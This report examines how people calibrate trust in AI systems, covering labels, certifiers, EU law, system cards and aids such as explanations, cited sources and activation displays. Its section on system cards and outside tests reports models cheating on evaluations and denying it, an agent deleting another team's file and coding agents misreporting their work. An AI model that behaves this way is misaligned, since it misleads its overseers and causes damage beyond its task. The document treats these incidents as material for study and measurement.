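Schlicker and colleagues describe the social level of the TrAM as a network with no strict order, in which secondary cues link many individual assessments. Users influence each other, and a user's bug report can lower the developer's own opinion of the system and lead to a repair. Each person judges by their own standards, which affect what they pass on.

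### From the developer to the doctor

Suppose a company tests the skin-cancer classifier from the earlier example, which correctly classifies 95% of images of light skin and 80% of images of dark skin. On 900 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, it makes 65 mistakes. Of these 1,000 images, 100 show melanomas. The classifier misses 40 of the melanomas, and its other 25 mistakes are false alarms. The company reports an accuracy of 93.5%.

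The figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the classifier performs poorly on dark skin and misses 40% of melanomas. A certifier that requires 90% accuracy accepts the figure and awards a label. A hospital's managers, who want shorter waiting lists, see the label, buy the system and email their staff to recommend it.

| Who | What they know | What they care about | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
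| Developer | All 65 mistakes | Doing better than rival systems | An accuracy of 93.5% |
| Certifier | The overall accuracy | A minimum of 90% | A label |
| Hospital managers | That the system has a label | Shorter waiting lists | A recommendation |
| Doctor | The label and the recommendation | Whether this patient has melanoma | Her experience with the system |

A doctor with a dark-skinned patient now knows much less about the classifier than its developer did, and her own experience may not correct this. She will notice a false alarm when a biopsy comes back clear, but she may never hear about a missed melanoma if the patient later goes to another hospital. If she tells her colleagues that the system works well, she is judging it only by the mistakes she could see. App store reviews have the same limitation. If Anna gives her medical chatbot five stars, Ben learns that she liked it, but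 not how often it was wrong.

The doctor might also count the same evidence several times. Suppose an endorsement is twice as likely for a good system as for a bad one, and she starts by giving the classifier a 50% chance of being good. Three independent endorsements would raise this to 89%. But if the certifier and the managers only passed on the developer's figure, she has just one independent endorsement, which would raise it to 67%.

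### How a secondary cue can mislead

Some people lie about a system, and Schlicker and colleagues give Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data as an example. Others are honest but mistaken, such as a colleague who recommends a system without knowing much about it. In the hospital example, the main problem was that information was left out. Developers may report a single figure to be brief, or withhold the rest of the information for legal reasons.

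Even an honest, correct and complete assessment can mislead someone with different standards. Ben might recommend a chatbot because it is accurate about drugs, while Anna cares mostly about privacy. If she assumes he checked the privacy terms, she may think the chatbot is trustworthy for her when it isn't. Schlicker and colleagues expect the same problem with labels that simply read "trustworthy AI". People may assume that the certifier shares their standards, so they may not examine the system themselves. Such a label should come with a summary of the certifier's standards.

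These problems need different remedies. An audit of the developer's data could expose a fraud, but it wouldn't help Anna if the auditor never considered privacy. Schlicker and colleagues hypothesize that people would judge systems more accurately if those who provide secondary cues made their standards explicit. So far, experiments on labels have mostly tested other questions.

### Traffic lights on smart fridges

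Shoppers have even less information than users, because they haven't tried the product. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) had 100 German-speaking adults rate pictures of smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Most of the products had a traffic-light label, with red, yellow and green showing low, intermediate and high compliance with the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group. The rest had no label. Half of all the products came with an advertising slogan.

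People's trust, acceptance and intention to use the products were lowest with red labels, higher with yellow and highest with green. They were also willing to pay more for a product with a better label. Their opinions of the brands did not change, perhaps because they saw each brand with its label only once before rating it. The slogans, such as "Listens. Thinks things through", had no effect on the ratings.

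The labels had more influence on people who generally trusted AI or rated their own knowledge of it highly. These people rated green products higher and red products lower than other participants did. Pfeuffer suggests that people may need some knowledge of AI to benefit from a label, but warns that many ratings of red products were already near the bottom of the scale, which could have distorted the pattern.

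Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. Pfeuffer calls this a bias and argues that it strongly supports making labels compulsory. But treating an unlabelled product like a yellow one seems reasonable for someone who knows nothing about it and has seen as many red labels as green ones.

The guess becomes a problem when companies can choose whether to display their label. A company whose fridge would get a red label could leave it off, and shoppers would treat the fridge as if it had a yellow one. Shoppers ought to take a missing label as a warning, but Pfeuffer's results suggest that they might not, although nothing in the experiment gave participants a reason to suspect that a company was hiding a bad result. A compulsory label would stop companies from hiding bad results.

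Pfeuffer's experiment supports the conclusion that people understood the labels and followed them. It can't show whether the labels made anyone's trust more accurate, because the products didn't exist and so had no actual trustworthiness for people's trust to match. Pfeuffer also paired products and labels at random, to separate the labels' effect from that of the products' appearance. Pfeuffer's own conclusion, that labels communicate trustworthiness effectively and help people to calibrate their judgements, therefore goes further than the results support.

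In an earlier experiment with 102 people, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) compared text labels with graphical labels that gave the same information about data security and privacy. People trusted products with text labels more, but would pay more for those with graphical labels. Since the information was the same, their trust can't have been exactly right in both cases, which is another reason to distinguish how much people trust a product from how accurate that trust is. Products without a label again got about the same ratings as those with an intermediate label.

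### Certified to read job applications

Many proposed labels have no levels and show only that a system has passed. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such labels. The first two used MyJob, a fictional system that decides which job applicants get an interview, and had 128 and 232 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. The third added systems for university admissions, music and television series, and had 846 participants, chosen to represent the UK population.

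Participants rated the systems on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label than without one. The simple label presented the system as certified trustworthy AI, and the detailed label also listed the seven requirements.

| | Experiment 1, simple label | Experiment 2, simple label | Experiment 2, detailed label | Experiment 3, detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
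| Trust in the system's ability | 0.95 | 2.06 | 2.63 | 0.79 |
| Trust in its goodwill and integrity | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.97 | 0.94 |
| Intention to use it | 1.10 | 2.21 | 2.46 | 0.64 |

The labels raised all three ratings in every experiment, so the direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is much less certain. The simple label raised trust in MyJob's ability about twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, even though both experiments used the same fictional system and recruited people in the same way.

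In the third experiment, the label raised trust about as much for music recommendations as for job applications, although an earlier study had found that people want labels more when the stakes are high. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may take a label as a general sign of credibility and assume that the certifier has dealt with the risks.

Labels also affected how people saw systems without one. In the third experiment, everyone rated a second system and read that it had not received a certificate. People whose other system had a label rated the unlabelled system's ability at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.21 among people who saw no labels. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. This differs from the result for Pfeuffer's fridges, perhaps because de Almeida and colleagues explicitly told people that the certificate was missing.

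Whether such changes in trust are good depends on the certifier. Suppose 50 of 100 hiring systems are good. A careful certifier labels 45 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones, while a careless one labels any 50 whose developers pay its fee.

| | Labelled systems that are good | Unlabelled systems that are good |
|---|---|---|
| Careful certifier | 90% | 10% |
| Careless certifier | About 50% | About 50% |

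People would be right to trust labelled systems more, or unlabelled ones less, only if the certifier were careful, and the participants could not have told a careful certifier from a careless one. De Almeida and colleagues see labels as a way to match users' trust to a system's actual trustworthiness, but their experiments measured only trust and intentions. They also warn that if certification is slow or biased, users will find it hard to judge the systems that lack a label.

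The detailed label comes close to what Schlicker and colleagues recommend, because it lists the certifier's requirements. It raised trust in MyJob's ability by about half a point more than the simple label did. But an applicant can't tell from a word such as "transparency" what the certifier required. If a label let people compare the certifier's standards with their own, it should raise some people's trust and lower others'. An increase in average trust can't show whether this happened.

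### System cards and outside tests

Developers of large AI models often publish a system card, a report on a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, but they also decide what to report. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, gives the example of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The card reported that the model passed nearly all of the cybersecurity tasks in Cybench, but it didn't report any check for cheating.

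Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary conditions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. They passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. These results show that a reader needs to know whether anyone checked for cheating, though they don't show that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in Anthropic's own test.

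Users can't find out whether a model is trustworthy just by asking it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes outside tests of many AI models. Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers themselves, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch. One of the tracker's 17 tests measures how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, cheat on ordinary jobs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

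| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

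These figures are useful to someone choosing an agent to work unsupervised, because the differences are far too large to ignore. They are little help in judging whether a model gives good medical advice. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but it also often guessed instead of declining to answer in Artificial Analysis's test. Treating its 0.8% figure as a general grade for honesty would be the same mistake as reading one's own standards into a label.

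An average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon would score 8% if it cheated in every run of two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 8% of the runs in every scenario. The first pattern would matter a great deal to a company whose work resembled those two scenarios, and very little to most others.

The rate doesn't measure how much harm the cheating does, since each run either counts as cheating or doesn't. The Decoder reports that AISI warned the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant. More capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage.

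The instructions a model receives also affect how often it cheats. In Kouremetis's study, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, though some instructions against cheating increased it in four models. A company that gives its agents different instructions from those in a published test may therefore see a different rate.

Testers can also miss cases. AISI used a language model to search its records for cheating and describes its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts reflect what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

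Records of real work avoid the artificial scenarios but have the same detection problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. The 2% figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definition of bad behaviour differ.

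News reports alter the results again. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but Gray Swan's figure is a share of runs, and 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be less than one scenario. According to the headline of Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on "complex tasks", while Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary. Readers who remember only the companies' names could also misjudge a model, since the rates for Google's models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

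### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes some cues compulsory for high-risk uses, which include decisions about hiring and promotion. The provider of a high-risk system must give the organisations that use it instructions stating its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. If the skin-cancer classifier counted as high-risk, as medical AI often does, the hospital's managers should learn how it performs on dark skin. But the instructions are for the hospital, and a patient may never see them.

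Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and then attach the CE mark, which the EU uses for many other products. An outside body takes part in the assessment for many medical devices, but the provider of a hiring system does the assessment alone, so the mark on a hiring system is the provider's own declaration that it meets the requirements.

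Different rules apply to the general-purpose models behind most chatbots. Their developers must publish a summary of the content used for training. They must also prepare more detailed documentation for companies that build on the model and for regulators who request it, but they don't have to make it public. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and those for high-risk systems are among the last.

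The Act also requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Schlicker and colleagues point out that people can oversee a system effectively only if they can judge when to accept or reject its output. A doctor who knows only that the classifier has a CE mark has little basis for that judgement.

None of these rules creates a general label for trustworthy AI like the ones in the experiments. De Almeida and colleagues write that no official label is internationally accepted, though the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has begun to develop one.

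### Judging the assessor

The best argument for relying on experts is that most people can't test an AI system themselves. If a chatbot is wrong about 5% of rashes, Anna would need a dermatologist to mark about 450 of its answers to estimate its error rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. A testing organisation can do this once and publish the result for everyone. Schlicker and colleagues call this dependence "trust by proxy" and think it makes judging a system much more efficient.

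Anna then has to judge the organisation too. Schlicker and colleagues say that people who use secondary cues need to assess the trustworthiness of both the system and whoever provides the cues. The organisation's competence is as hidden as the chatbot's, so Anna again has to rely on cues.

People may not look very closely at who awards a label. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a foundation specialising in AI trustworthiness had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. Their trust in the system rose by almost a point out of seven, although they did not learn the foundation's name, who paid it or how often it had been wrong. They had little reason to be suspicious in an experiment about an imaginary system, but a company could describe a worthless certificate in much the same way.

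Even so, an assessor can be easier to judge than an AI system. One organisation may test hundreds of systems, so other experts have many chances to find its mistakes. Outsiders can also ask who pays it, whether it publishes its standards and whether other testers get similar results. Anna doesn't have to make these checks herself, as long as someone does and she would hear about a serious failure.

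*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI models but decided not to release it publicly. If the government approved a model under that framework, outsiders could not tell which standards the model had met.

Secrecy can also have a good reason. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, which makes the scores harder to inflate but also harder for readers to check. It does publish its methods and a policy on independence. The policy matters because the company appears to be testing its own product alongside other companies' models. The tracker's list of changes includes results for a model marked "Gray Swan Cygnet".

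Testers can also report very different results. Kouremetis reports that NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench records, far below the rates in Dreadnode's study. NIST had analysed old records collected for other purposes, while Dreadnode ran new tests and audited each one, so the results may not conflict. But an ordinary reader who saw only the two percentages could not tell which to believe, and would need another expert to explain the difference.

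## What helps people judge AI systems more accurately?

A label or a published test describes a system as a whole, but Anna also needs help judging the answer in front of her. Researchers have tried showing users explanations, sources, warnings and measurements from inside the model. Experiments on whether these aids work used to be rare. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of explainable AI studies had people interact with the systems.

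An aid improves people's judgement if they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose users accept 70% of a chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. An aid that changes these figures to 80% and 40% has improved their judgement, but one that changes them to 60% and 40% has only made them warier, because their acceptance of right and wrong answers fell by the same ten percentage points. A study that reports only the drop in acceptance of wrong answers would show the same result for both aids.

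The TrAM's four conditions suggest how an aid might help people judge an AI system. A link to a source makes a relevant cue available, highlighting a contradiction makes it easier to detect, and training could help people use the cues they have better. An aid can't help if it displays an irrelevant cue, however clearly.

### Why explanations raise trust in wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

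| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The difference in the first row is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes sounded more plausible than its right answers. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost 5. It also made people more confident and less interested in asking a follow-up question.

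An explanation can do this because a language model can argue for almost anything. Kim and colleagues got the explanations for Theta's wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. The fact that an answer comes with an explanation is therefore almost no evidence that it is right, though someone who examines the explanation's content may learn something from it. Many people don't examine it, and may judge it by its fluency.

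An explanation also has to be worth the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people in total. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations in these studies reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. If the medical chatbot works out a child's dose from her weight, Anna can check the multiplication in seconds. But to check the amount per kilogram, she has to look it up, and by then the explanation saves her little work.

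Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, which made them easy to check. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

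### Arguing both sides

If a one-sided explanation persuades people to accept an answer, also giving them the case against it might balance the effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about physics but would usually struggle to solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

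| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

The one-sided argument again led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, by amounts close to those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The two-sided version led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

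Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's judgement, and that reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. Their figures don't fully support this. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of roughly 7 points. The two-sided version's 7.3-point advantage on wrong answers could easily be chance. Arguing both sides is promising but needs a much larger trial.

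### Seeing the reasoning

Many chatbots now display some of the steps that come before an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people who are checking facts. Each of the 68 participants entered six factual questions and decided whether to accept a language model's answers. Three answers came with correct reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. In one example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning first places the city in California and then states that it is on the Atlantic.

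Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. When the reasoning was flawed, they also trusted the information less (3.81 versus 4.09 out of 5) and felt less confident in their decisions. So people notice errors in visible reasoning, at least on questions this easy. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when participants clicked a button.

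The result is harder to interpret as an improvement. In the Miami example the answer is right in both versions, so a person who rejects it because of the blunder about California makes the wrong decision, even though the inference is reasonable. In the TrAM's terms, that assessment is justified but inaccurate. A sloppy argument is some evidence that an answer is wrong, but a language model can reason badly and still answer correctly, or give a smooth argument for a wrong answer.

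Participants said they used the reasoning to check the model, and they asked for separate steps so they could see where it went wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend short, checkable steps linked to evidence, but they did not test this design. Their experiment also had no group that saw only answers, so it can't show whether visible reasoning is better than none.

People may also put too much weight on whether reasoning seems clear. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half of all the answers were correct, but when participants found the model's full reasoning helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct. Those judgements were right 56% of the time. When participants found the reasoning unhelpful, they judged far fewer answers to be correct and were right 67% of the time.

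### Sources that people can check

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than explanations did. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised agreement with its right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with its wrong ones by 10. The rise for right answers was not statistically significant on its own, but the links clearly affected right and wrong answers differently. When Theta also gave an explanation, as most chatbots do, links raised agreement with right answers by about 2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 6.

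Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, so any benefit they got from having links didn't come from reading the sources. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. Even 37% is low, given that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

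Chatbots have also cited sources that don't exist or don't support the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five, and made some of the citations random. Trust rose when there were citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. People therefore readily rely on the presence of a link, which is a poor cue. The linked page may be a good cue, and the link makes it available, but few people open the link to detect it.

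### Telling users what the model doubts

Sun and colleagues also ended some of the reasoning with a sentence in which the model professed to be sure or unsure of it.

| Sentence at the end of the reasoning | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in the decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Sure | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| Unsure | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

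Each sentence appeared equally often after correct and flawed reasoning, so it contained no information about the reasoning's quality. The sentences still raised or lowered people's trust without improving their judgement. Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggested that such wording can help if it matches the model's real confidence.

Another approach is to highlight words to which the model gave a low probability. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared this with two other aids in an experiment with 400 crowd workers. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and answered again. One group got only the advice. A second also read a fixed reminder to verify the information, a third saw the low-probability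 words in red or pink, and a fourth got hints that led to the answer without stating it.

The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
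| Hints without the answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and hints both significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people also followed less of the right advice. The second drop was not statistically significant, but for highlighting it was 14 points, which is too large to dismiss. One reason may be that the highlighted words were a weak cue. A model can give a word a low probability because several synonyms would do equally well, so readers can't tell from the colour whether the fact is uncertain or only the phrasing.

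The reminder was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice people followed. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every piece of advice, so it couldn't indicate which pieces were wrong. It may have prompted people to read the argument more carefully and notice cues that were already there. But the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio in the bean task, and with so many comparisons, the one significant result may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

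### Making users think first

People who see the AI's answer before forming their own may never think about the question. Designers can make them commit to their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or consider why the AI could be wrong. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing functions. Doctors and pilots used similar ones, such as checklists, before AI researchers adopted them.

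The best-known experiment is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). According to *AI Watchdog* and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), forcing people to think reduced their reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did. People often disliked the versions that worked best.

Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog*, three such devices failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, particularly among participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment also had to answer before seeing any advice, and with plain advice they still followed wrong suggestions 56% of the time. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped a little.

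Ghosh and colleagues tested whether asking people questions about an AI's plan would reduce overreliance. The 214 participants used AI for writing tasks, and the AI showed them a step-by-step plan along with a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would differ if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing the mental effort people reported. Asking both kinds of question was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and possibly worse. However, people who look for faults may also reject good drafts, so a fall in overreliance doesn't by itself show that they are judging the AI more accurately.

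Prompts like these are meant to improve utilisation, and they can work only if the user already has relevant knowledge. If Ben writes down what he knows about a drug before asking the chatbot, he is more likely to notice if the answer conflicts with his notes. The same exercise would do little to help Anna judge an answer about a rash she doesn't recognise.

### Looking inside the model

The aids described so far work with text, but a chatbot's manner can change gradually over a long conversation without any single reply looking strange. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a display to help people notice this drift. It uses the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text.

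The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal workings are open to inspection. They chose six pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, toxic and respectful, or sycophantic and honest. For each pair, they instructed the model to show one trait and then the other, and averaged its activations in each case. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, **v**, that represents the trait. When a user sends a message, the program takes the activation **a** at the end of the message, just before the model starts its reply, and calculates

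*s* = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖².

The score *s* measures how far the activation points in the trait's direction. The program then rescales the score so users can compare traits.

Users saw the scores in a ring-shaped chart beside the chat, with a longer wedge for a stronger trait. A second chart below it showed how one trait changed from message to message. After each message, the interface displayed a notice in the chat about the trait that had changed most and made the corresponding parts of the charts pulse.

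The 246 participants, all US residents aged 18 to 76, had two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and the other with a chatbot whose instructions encouraged opinions and role-play. Nobody saw a display in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a chart of only the starting scores, and 80 to the full display, which kept updating. Before and after each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on every trait from −10 to +10. The main measure was the gap between their final ratings and the chatbot's average scores.

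In the first conversation, people's final ratings were typically six or seven points away from the scores. In the second, the gap was modestly smaller for people with a display than for those without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. The gap was also smaller with the updating display than with the fixed chart, by 0.32 standard deviations. Displays helped mostly in conversations with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores changed more.

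During the study, people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour and trusted it more, although their ratings were no more accurate. People with a display showed neither increase. This may be the most useful result for anyone worried about overtrust.

The main difficulty is that the researchers measured accuracy against the same scores that the display showed. Participants who roughly copied the charts would have done well even if the scores did not describe the chatbot's behaviour. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, not one reading. But the updating display kept a history of each trait, so a careful reader could have estimated the average.

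One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, ignored the display, found the replies "very kind and empathetic" and gave the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score was negative after every message, so the researchers count the rating as a large error. But the replies did read as supportive, and the score may have been wrong instead.

The researchers checked the scores by writing instructions that asked the model to show each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the scores followed those levels closely. But the human raters in that check judged the instructions, not the replies that users would read. The check for sycophancy in conversation is also less reassuring. Messages designed to make the assistant more sycophantic moved its sycophancy score by only 0.06 on average, while messages designed to make it more empathetic moved its empathy score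 by 0.66.

In the TrAM's terms, the display makes a hidden cue available and the pulsing helps people detect it, but the cue's relevance is still uncertain. Participants didn't have to accept or reject factual answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether Anna could use a rising sycophancy score to catch bad advice.

### Training people on the system's mistakes

Users could also learn from seeing a system fail before they depend on it. Such training is meant to improve utilisation, but it may only lower trust. When Ryser and colleagues showed people a hallucination during their survey, some lost trust immediately, but this doesn't show that they could recognise the next one. Nourani and colleagues found that early mistakes can also leave a lasting bad impression.

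Training people to spot an AI system's mistakes probably helps more when the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a chatbot gives Anna 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and she has time to check 35 with her pharmacist. If training has taught her only that the chatbot makes mistakes, she might check 35 at random and catch about 7, leaving her with about 87 right answers. But suppose the training showed her that it often gets doses wrong. If 35 of the answers concern doses and 15 of those are wrong, checking them would leave her with 95 right answers.

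The experiments by Jones and colleagues come closest to testing this, but their feedback taught people an adviser's overall record, not which kinds of answer to doubt. General education about AI has even less direct support. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found a stronger link between explanations and understanding among people who knew more about AI. However, participants rated their own understanding rather than being tested on it.

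### Aids that people like

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which aids work. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people thought questions about changing a step were more helpful, but questions about assumptions reduced overreliance more. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment most often said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model had written that argument after the AI answered, and the people who read it accepted more wrong answers than any other group.

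Asking people whether their trust is well judged doesn't solve the problem. In Rehman's survey, people who trusted their AI system more were also more likely to believe that their trust matched its performance. People who trust a system too much would presumably believe this too. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction could easily end up with fluent, one-sided explanations and no awkward questions.

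### What better judgement costs

Checking takes time. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they had sources but didn't open any. People in Bo and colleagues' experiment also took significantly longer to process the hints than plain advice. An extra minute is worth spending before stopping a prescribed medicine, but few people would spend it on every question about sunburn.

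Caution also leads to worse decisions when the AI is usually right, because users reject more good advice. Experiments tend to hide this effect because about half of the AI advice in them is wrong. We can estimate it from Bo and colleagues' logic questions. If the AI is right in half of its disagreements with the user, highlighting raises the share of good decisions about whether to follow it from 55% to 57%. If the AI is right in 90% of them, highlighting lowers the share from 64% to 53%.

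The same reasoning applies to whether a chatbot should explain its answers or only link to sources. Kim and colleagues' participants caught more of Theta's mistakes with sources alone, but followed more of its right answers when they also had an explanation. Their figures suggest that giving both leads to more correct answers than sources alone when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. These estimates assume that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI. They also count every mistake equally, though some matter far more than others. A designer might therefore reserve the more demanding aids for questions where a mistake would be serious.

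The table summarises how each method did on right and wrong answers.

| Method | Condition it tries to repair | Effect on answers accepted | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | Availability | More right and more wrong | Fairly strong: two experiments agree |
| Arguments for and against | Availability | More right, fewer wrong | Weak: 25 people per group |
| Visible reasoning | Availability | More right, wrong about the same or slightly fewer | Weak: small groups, and flawed steps can discredit right answers |
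| Links to real sources | Availability | Fewer wrong, perhaps more right | Moderate: one large experiment |
| Highlighted uncertain words | Availability and detection | Fewer wrong, probably fewer right | Moderate for caution, poor for better judgement |
| Reminder to verify | Detection | More right, fewer wrong on one of two tasks | Weak |
| Prompts to think first | Utilisation | Often fewer wrong, effect on right unclear | Mixed |
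| Activation display | Availability and detection | Not tested | Moderate for matching the display's scores, none for judging answers |
| Training on mistakes | Utilisation | Unclear | Indirect |
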